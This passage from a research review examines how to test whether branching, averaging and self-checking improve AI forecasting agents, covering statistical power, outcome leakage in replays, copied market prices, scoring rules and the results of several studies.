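where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. To detect a Brier difference of 0.01 when s is 0.10, the test needs 7.84 × 100 = 784 questions. Without pairing, if each arm's scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, it would need 6,272 questions per arm.

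Some confidence intervals in the study by Liptay and colleagues imply values of s between about 0.10 and 0.13. At 0.13, the test needs 1,325 questions. Because s may be smaller when the arms share a model and evidence, a small pilot could show that the test needs many fewer questions. Halving the difference the test must detect quadruples the number of questions.

These calculations treat the questions as independent, but many questions depend on the same event. The result of a presidential election, for example, affects forecasts about student loans, tariffs and court appointments. Suppose the 784 questions come in groups of four, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated branches, each group provides as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent questions, so the whole set provides as much as about 314. The test would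 need 1,960 questions to match the precision of 784 independent ones. When estimating uncertainty, the developer should treat each group as a unit.

A forecaster can also score well by gambling when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that treats one of two equally likely election results as certain and bases every other forecast on that result. Half the time this forecaster does extremely well and may top a leaderboard, although an honest forecaster would have a better expected score. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each.

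### Live tests and replays

A live test uses questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the public leaderboard ForecastBench combines questions that a program generates from databases, for example on share prices or armed conflicts, with questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

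FutureX, the leaderboard on which MiroFlow competed, is less suited to testing probabilities because two of its four difficulty levels, worth 70% of the overall score (*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, 2026), use open-ended questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) therefore leaves those two levels out when it compares probability forecasts.

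In a replay, an agent forecasts events that have already happened, using only older evidence. Liptay and colleagues built Bench to the Future 2 from questions about late 2025 and a saved collection of web pages. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. The agent decides which forecasts to update and when to move to the next day, and it learns the answers as questions resolve.

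| Test | Type | Questions | Evidence | When results arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | live | 500 per round | current web | main leaderboard after 50 days |
| FutureX | live | a new set each week | current web | after about two weeks |
| Bench to the Future 2 | replay | 1,417, yes or no | about 10,100 saved pages per question | at once |
| FutureSim | replay | 330, free-form | 7.4 million dated news articles | at the end of a run |

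FutureSim's agents name up to five possible answers to each question and give each a probability. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in those probabilities, including the error on the correct answer even if the agent didn't name it. An agent that gives 60% to the right candidate and 30% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.75. Giving no answer scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores −1.

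Live tests are slow, and nobody can repeat one later under the same conditions. *Belief-State Management* excluded three agents from its ForecastBench results because they ran after the deadline and could have looked up the outcomes. At the time, 229 questions had resolved. If s is 0.10, the smallest difference detectable with that many questions is about 0.019, nearly twice the target in the example.

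Replays give quick results, but they usually restrict the agent's tools and web access, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* points out. A developer can refine a branching method on a replay, then run the final version once on live questions, alongside the other arms.

Wrong answer keys affect both kinds of test. Bench to the Future 2 selects its questions from the output of an automated system. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* estimates that this system resolves questions with about 95% accuracy. If 5% of answers were wrong at random, an event with a true probability of 2% would be recorded as happening 6.8% of the time. A self-check that made every forecast slightly more cautious could then improve the score without improving the forecasts. Liptay and colleagues reduced this problem by removing questions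 at risk of being resolved incorrectly.

### How outcomes leak into replays

A model may have learned the outcome of a question during training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but some models know about later events. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of outcomes from its training on their questions from October 2025. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 without any tools answered 69.2% of their questions correctly, but 52.7% when they removed questions that had opened before its cutoff. The remaining questions may also have been harder, so memory doesn't necessarily account for the whole drop.

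Searches can reveal the outcome too. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found information from after the cutoff date in date-restricted results from Google and DuckDuckGo. Some pages change without getting a new date, and others carry recent comments or sidebars. Which old pages a search returns can also hint at the outcome. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results included one on how the Electoral College works, which became relevant to that date only in 2021.

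*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences: filtering searches by date, having a language model screen the results, limiting the dates that other tools can return, and blocking pages that report the outcome. A saved collection of pages is safer if someone saved it before the outcome was known.

Sometimes a question reveals its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a 2025 test includes this question with a known answer, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. Questions that a model writes from old news can also hint at the answer by being too specific, such as whether police will find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

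A paired test doesn't cancel the effect of leakage, because some procedures benefit from leakage more than others. An agent that explores eight branches may make eight times as many searches, which gives it more chances to find a page with the answer. Giving every arm the same evidence removes this advantage, but models may still recall outcomes from training. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so an arm that reasons for longer may be more likely to recall an outcome.

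### Copied market prices

Questions from prediction markets come with a strong forecast, the market price, that an agent can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines this problem on ForecastBench, where many forecasters see the market price in their prompts. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

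ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, calculated as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives a score of 50. On market questions, its own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

These figures suggest that self-validation can easily look better than it is. If a draft forecast moves away from the price and the check moves it back, the score will usually improve, even though the model has only returned to a number in its prompt. The test should therefore hide the price from every arm, or show it to all of them and include the unchanged price as another baseline. Hiding it is difficult when agents can search the web. Dominus also notes that a forecast close to the price may still reflect the forecaster's own judgment.

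### What a yes-or-no score can hide

Suppose two forecasts each give a 30% chance that the Lisbon flight will be more than an hour late. In one, even a bad delay is about 70 minutes, while in the other it could be five hours. Both get the same Brier score on the yes-or-no question, but they have very different consequences for a traveller with a meeting the next morning.

A test can score forecasts of the whole range of possibilities by asking for several percentiles and using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that the two scores can rank models differently. They asked models to forecast long games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about building civilisations. More capable models tended to do better on yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45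 between capability and accuracy, but worse on CRPS, with a correlation of −0.42.

The researchers traced the problem to the 90th percentile, which capable models set too high because they projected that rapid growth would continue. On 1,339 historical measles seasons, the correlation was −0.41 for CRPS at the longest range, while the yes-or-no score showed no clear trend.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a November study by the same research group, came to a different conclusion about the errors. It found that more capable models gave better percentile forecasts in FreeCiv (0.59), and that upper percentiles were too low. In a calibrated forecast, the outcome exceeds the 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In the study, it did so 55.8% of the time in FreeCiv at 150 turns ahead, and 82.3% of the time in the measles data at 20 weeks. The study used different questions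 and replayed each game many times, which may explain some of the disagreement about FreeCiv. A single yes-or-no threshold can miss the typical error, whether it is too high or too low.

### Actions that nobody took

Only one future happens, so a forecasting test can't grade predictions about the results of actions nobody took, such as keeping a booking that the agent changed. FutureSim avoids this problem by using only events the agents can't influence. Such a test measures how well a procedure predicts events, which is only part of choosing a good action.

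A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether the traveller will make her connection if the agent keeps her booking. The question resolves only if the condition comes true, and even then the answer can mislead. If agents keep bookings mainly when delays are short, 90% of the travellers who keep theirs may catch the second flight, but someone with a 40-minute delay may have a lower chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a political example. A bad economy may cause the Democrats to win an election and then stay bad afterwards, so the economy could do worse after Democratic victories even if the party's policies don't harm it.

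An airline could separate the effect of rebooking from the reasons for it by choosing at random whenever two options seemed equally good. Most real decisions don't allow this, so Lee and colleagues used simulated worlds that they could replay. They saved the state of a simulated game or epidemic, gave the model a written report on it, and ran the simulation forward from that point about 1,000 times with different random events. They took the share of runs in which an event occurred as its probability q and scored a forecast f as (f − q)², so the score didn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. In the earlier example, the forecast of 0.7 would beat 0.6 by exactly 0.01 on one question.

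Some runs of the epidemic simulation also vaccinated 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21. The vaccine's true effect is the difference between these runs and the runs without it, and every model tested did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The FreeCiv questions gave models a fact about the later game and asked for a new forecast. When the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. None did better than a baseline that ignored the fact and used typical results from other games.

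Such replays are closer to what an agent needs when it compares actions. However, the simulation starts from the complete state of the world, while the model sees only the report, so even an ideal forecaster might not reach a score of zero. Games are also simpler than airports, and a method that predicts FreeCiv well may not help travellers.

### Grading the reasoning

A forecast can be right for bad reasons, so Chi and colleagues grade the reasoning as well as the probability. After each of their 345 questions resolves, a language model collects evidence on what happened and builds a graph of dated events that made the outcome more or less likely. The agent gets one grade for accuracy and another for the share of its sources that appear in this evidence. If the agent drew a causal graph with its forecast, it gets a third grade for how many of the five most important events it predicted to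 within a week of when they happened.

The grades for reasoning are only loosely related to accuracy. When agents could search and draw graphs, they anticipated 10.8% of the key events in correct forecasts and 8.0% in incorrect ones. The gap was larger for sources, where the figures were 62.6% and 48.0%. Without search, the gap on key events was less than half a percentage point.

Human reviewers checked 492 events in the reference graphs and accepted 336 of them, or 68%. They rejected most of the others for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. The graphs also leave out events that could have happened but didn't. If an agent gives a 30% chance to a second delay in Lisbon and the delay doesn't happen, its warning earns no credit, even if it was reasonable. A branching agent also has an advantage on the third grade, because it can anticipate more of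 the key events just by listing more possibilities.

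## What forecasting tests have found about branching and self-checking

On public tests, AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. Some of the best systems combine many forecasts of the same question or have one model review the reasoning of others. But a system's overall score doesn't show which steps made it accurate, and only a handful of studies have tested these two separately.

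### How well AI systems forecast

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems on ForecastBench had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One-sided tests of the difference gave p = 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On prediction-market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast.

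The human side of this comparison is weak because the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a database. It adds that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to decision-makers, so it has a stake in how human and AI forecasters compare.

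The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. If these points use the same scale as Metaculus's peer score, which is 100 times a difference in natural logarithms, a lead of 0.26 amounts to giving an event that happens a probability of 60.2% instead of 60%.

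The high p-value and the size of the lead together imply a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the result doesn't show that the two teams were equally good. In *FutureEval spring results*, the 95% interval for the bot team ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead. Individual rankings were less favourable to the bots than the team result, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

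How impressive a bot's rank is depends on who else is ranked. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that placed 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 participants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, considers them close to human performance but likens recent tournament placings to exhibition results.

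### Why a ranking doesn't show what helped

Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. The system ranks first, but its rank reflects all these steps, along with the choice of models and the quality of the searches, so it isn't enough to show that the final review helps.

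Surveys of bot developers have a similar problem. *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, based on 39 developers' answers, concludes that the software built around a model matters much more once everyone uses a frontier model. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares the features of 48 bots with their scores in spring 2026. But a developer who runs ten forecasts per question probably also spends more on models and searches, so a correlation between repeated forecasts and accuracy could come from the repetition or the extra spending.

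Measuring the effect of one step requires a controlled comparison on many questions. The test by Liptay and colleagues used 1,417 questions and can detect a Brier score difference of 0.004. Most tests of branching and self-checking have used far fewer questions.

### From imagined timelines to a probability

WorldFork, a system by Wen and Gui, is the most direct test so far of whether simulating several futures improves a forecast. According to WorldFork's *Runtime Walkthrough*, a model first turns a description of the situation into a small simulated world with named people, population groups, relationships and scheduled events. The simulation then advances in fixed steps of, for example, 12 hours.

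At each step:

1. a model decides what each group does, then what each named person does;
2. the software carries out the events that are due and updates the state of the world;
3. a supervising model reviews the result and can end a timeline or split it in two.

When a timeline splits, the new branch inherits the current state and all scheduled events, and the two timelines divide the original's probability between them. They then develop separately. The supervising model and preset rules determine how the probability is divided, so the shares aren't observed frequencies.

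At the end, the software judges whether the event happened in each timeline and adds up the shares. By default, according to WorldFork's *Reporting* page, it splits the share of unresolved timelines evenly between yes and no. In the Lisbon example, where the traveller made her connection in timelines totalling 65% and 5% remained unresolved, the forecast would be 67.5%.

Wen and Gui tested WorldFork on 24 questions about past events, masked to limit what the model could recall about them. With branching, the Brier score improved from 0.282 to 0.214, and the forecast was better on 17 of the 24 questions. If branching made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 6.4% of the time. The confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. Wen and Gui call the result pilot evidence. In their companion paper, they say they explored several comparisons, which makes a chance result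 more likely.

WorldFork also started from a very poor baseline. Without branching, it scored worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Simply switching to 50% for every question would have achieved nearly half of the improvement.

A milder correction might have achieved most of this improvement. Suppose the forecasts without branching were all either 10% or 90%. Moving each one halfway to 50% would have improved the score from 0.282 to about 0.226. Branching tends to move forecasts toward 50% whatever the timelines contain, because timelines seldom all end the same way and unresolved ones count as half a yes.

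Averaging alone could also explain the improvement if the standard deviation between runs was about 0.26. That is more than three times what Liptay and colleagues measured for ordinary forecasts, but plausible for forecasts that each rely on a single imagined course of events. Running the version without branching as many times as WorldFork has timelines, then averaging the results, would settle the question.

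An equal blend of WorldFork's forecast and a direct forecast scored 0.205, better than WorldFork's own 0.214. This doesn't show that the timelines added anything to the direct forecast. The arithmetic of averages implies only that the direct forecast scored at least 0.196, so it could have been better or worse than WorldFork's.

A larger test is feasible if the true improvement is as large as the measured 0.068. Since the interval includes zero, the per-question differences between the two versions probably had a standard deviation of at least 0.17. With that much variation, about 50 questions would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.068, but detecting one of 0.02 would take more than 550.

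### Repeating a forecast and averaging

There is better evidence for repeating forecasts without imagined timelines. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), an agent that searches the web and looks up data for up to ten steps. After each step, it rewrites a short summary of its belief, which includes a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions.

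BLF makes five independent attempts at each question. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), averages the five values and converts the result back. The earlier forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have log-odds of 0, 0.85 and 2.20. Their average of 1.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, slightly further from 50% than the plain average of 0.70. BLF can also multiply the average log-odds by a factor below 1, which moves the forecast towards 50%, and can then adjust the forecast for over- or underconfidence on other questions.

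Murphy tested BLF in a replay of 400 ForecastBench questions with 791 resolution dates, mostly using Gemini 3.1 Pro. A later audit estimated the remaining leakage at 1.5%. The table shows how changes to the system affected the Brier Index, where higher scores are better. The starting score was 69.4 in every row except the one for the five attempts, which comes from a separate comparison. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

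| Change | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer, without search or data tools | −9.2 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| No web search | −8.4 | −0.7 (n.s.) | −4.6 |
| All searches at once, followed by reasoning | +1.7 (n.s.) | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| No belief summary | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Smaller model (Gemini 3 Flash) | −3.8 | −0.8 (n.s.) | −2.3 |
| One attempt instead of five | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
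| No data tools | +2.0 | −2.8 | −0.4 (n.s.) |
| Medium thinking budget | +0.4 (n.s.) | −0.1 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| Adjustment for over- or underconfidence | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.5 (n.s.) | −0.1 (n.s.) |

Five attempts improved Brier scores modestly, by about 0.009 on market questions and 0.005 on dataset questions. These gains are close to what averaging would produce, given the variation between runs that Liptay and colleagues reported. Three attempts scored only 0.2 points below five, so most of the gain came from the first three.

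According to the paper's abstract, both the move towards 50% and the final adjustment brought significant gains, but the ForecastBench results don't support this for BLF. The best factor for the move towards 50% was 1, which means no move. The final adjustment changed BLF's overall score by between −0.1 and +0.4 points, depending on the setup, and neither change was significant. It did improve the score by 2.7 points for a simpler forecaster that relied on market prices and historical base rates without searching.

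Removing web search worsened the forecasts about four times as much as going from five attempts to one, which supports the view that outside evidence matters most. But the belief summary also made a large difference, even though it contains no new observations. It may work like the reminders in Chen and Chen's household game, by keeping important findings in view during a long search. It may also lead the agent to better searches, in which case part of the gain comes from new evidence. Murphy didn't separate these explanations by giving every version the same pages, or compare the summary with neutral text of the same length.

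Averaging several attempts can dilute evidence found in only one of them. One question was whether WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In four of five attempts, the agent missed that the site uses static map images, which take years to update. In the fifth, it found this late in its search and lowered its forecast from 65% to 28%. The site didn't make the change in time, so the fifth forecast, which was the lowest, was more accurate than the average of all five.

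On market questions, BLF scored 85.2 when given market prices, significantly higher than the 81.5 scored by the prices alone. By contrast, Dominus found no ForecastBench entrant that demonstrably beat the price. BLF scored only 77.1 without the price, so its advantage came from combining its own research with the market's forecast. The test was a replay, so the result still needs confirmation on live questions.

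Averaging can also do harm when it includes weak forecasters. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, compared with 0.26 for the top ten. An average forecast can improve on its members' mean score, but that mean may be poor. Suppose ten bots each give an event 80%, ten weaker ones each give it 30%, and it happens. The average of 55% scores 0.20, better than the twenty bots' mean score of 0.27 but much worse than the 0.04 the first ten would have scored alone.

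This comparison covers hundreds of different bots, so it is weak evidence about repeated runs of one agent, which are all about equally good. It is more relevant to a developer who wants branches from different models. The comparison may also somewhat overstate the gap between the two teams, if Metaculus selected the top ten partly by their results on the same questions it then used to score them.

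### Giving each branch its own line of research

Branches can also differ in the evidence they look for. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, a planner does a few searches and then assigns two to four agents different angles to research, such as historical base rates, recent indicators or reasons why the obvious answer may be wrong. Another agent compares their reports, searches again if they conflict, and gives the final answer.

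For the Lisbon flight, one agent might look up how often this connection fails, another the current queue at passport control, and a third whether the Chicago flight is also late.

The researchers compared this system with majority votes among three and five runs of an ordinary agent, using GPT-5.4 and the same web tools for all three methods. The system with separate angles scored higher than both votes on 61 questions from FutureX and on 80 from the prediction market Polymarket. On the Polymarket questions, it made 47.1 tool calls on average, compared with 51.4 for the vote among three runs and 81.0 for the vote among five, so its advantage can't be due to additional searching.

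The design is stronger than WorldFork's in this respect, because it includes a vote with a similar research budget. But both sets of questions are small, and each vote was run only once, while the other results are averages of three runs. The scores also measure whether an answer is right, so they don't show whether the agent's probabilities improved. And since the angles changed which pages the agents read, the gain may come from better evidence rather than better reasoning. Giving an ordinary agent all the pages the separate agents found would help settle this.

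The same work shows how much leakage can distort a replay. A language model given the correct answer screened every search result and web page, removing anything that revealed the answer or was dated after the forecast. On the FutureX questions, this lowered the scores of five ordinary agents by 25 to 37 points, about half of what they had scored with unrestricted web access. The filter can also remove legitimate early evidence that points strongly to the right answer, so the drop may overstate the effect of leakage. Even so, if branching raises scores in an unfiltered replay, the reason could easily be that it helps agents find the leaked answer.

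### Reviewing forecasts before combining them

Runs that read each other's reasoning could use a decisive fact that only one of them found. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three models forecast each question independently. Each then read all three forecasts with their reasoning, criticised them and gave a new forecast. The group's forecast was the median of the three new forecasts.

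Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these models. In some groups all members received the same background information, while in others each received a different part of it. The table shows the average log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before review | After review | Change | p |
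|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The significant improvement, from 0.501 to 0.481, is small, comparable to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm also ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the review had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be 6.6%.

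Comparing the two kinds of group is more informative, because copies of one model also got a second look at the question, extra computation and three sets of reasoning to criticise, and they didn't improve. So the benefit for mixed groups, if it is real, probably comes from reading a different model's reasoning. When all members had the same background information, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, which is roughly 2.5 standard errors if the groups are treated as independent. When each member had different information, the gap was only about one standard error.

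This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that models gain more from an unrelated checker than from checking their own work. Schneider and Schramm can't say whether sharing facts would help, because the background information didn't improve the forecasts even before the review. They also compared the review, which required six forecasts, with a median of only three. Comparing it with the median of six independent forecasts from the same three models would show whether the second round is worth the three extra forecasts.

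In Murphy's results, using a language model to settle the final forecast did worse than taking a simple average of the attempts, which is another reason for caution about reviews. Cassi's system ends with a similar step and still ranks first on ForecastBench. Its version of the step may work better, or the rest of the system may make up for it.

A model might instead learn from how its past forecasts turned out. Kacholia (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, had nine models review those outcomes and rewrite their own instructions for the next forecasts. Their forecasts didn't improve. Some of the models were trained to reason at length, though all nine are now out of date.

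Because the models knew the real outcomes, Kacholia's result is some evidence against the view that self-checking helps when it draws on outside evidence. That evidence is limited, though, because the models reflected on only five or ten questions at a time. Reliably detecting a small difference between two sets of instructions takes hundreds of questions, so a model that rewrites its instructions after ten outcomes is mostly responding to luck. An unlikely event that happened may look like an error even if 10% was the right forecast. The result therefore counts more against revising instructions after small batches than against learning from a thousand resolved forecasts.

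It also leaves open whether a model can improve a single forecast by criticising its draft before the outcome is known. Schneider and Schramm's test comes closest, but its models read three forecasts instead of one. For MiroThinker-H1, whose developers built it around verification, the only forecasting evidence is three selected examples. A direct test would compare a revised draft with the average of several plain forecasts that together used the same amount of compute.

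### When reasoning isn't the best source of a forecast

Some forecasting questions need little reasoning. The historical frequency may be hard to beat when predicting whether a share price will be higher in a month, for example, and reasoning at length may make an agent's estimate worse. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared agents that searched, reasoned, deferred to the market price or relied on similar past cases, using questions like those on ForecastBench. Similar past cases worked best for questions from some sources, and market prices or cautious baselines worked best for others.

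Wang then built a rule that chooses among these methods based on factors such as how much historical data exists, whether there is a market price, how strong the evidence is, and whether it conflicts. One version updates its thresholds as questions resolve and applies them only to later questions, so the thresholds aren't fitted to the answers it has to predict. Over 16 later rounds, this version had the best average Brier score among Wang's systems without random variation. The gain was modest, and simple baselines that used history or search remained highly competitive.

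Murphy's ablations also show that effects depend on the type of question. Removing the data tools improved BLF's forecasts on market questions by 2.0 points but worsened them on dataset questions by 2.8, and these mostly cancelled to give an overall effect of −0.4. Running all the searches at once did not hurt forecasts on market questions but made them much worse on dataset questions. If a test of branching or self-checking reports only one average, a developer could miss such a split and might add the extra step to questions where it makes the forecast worse.
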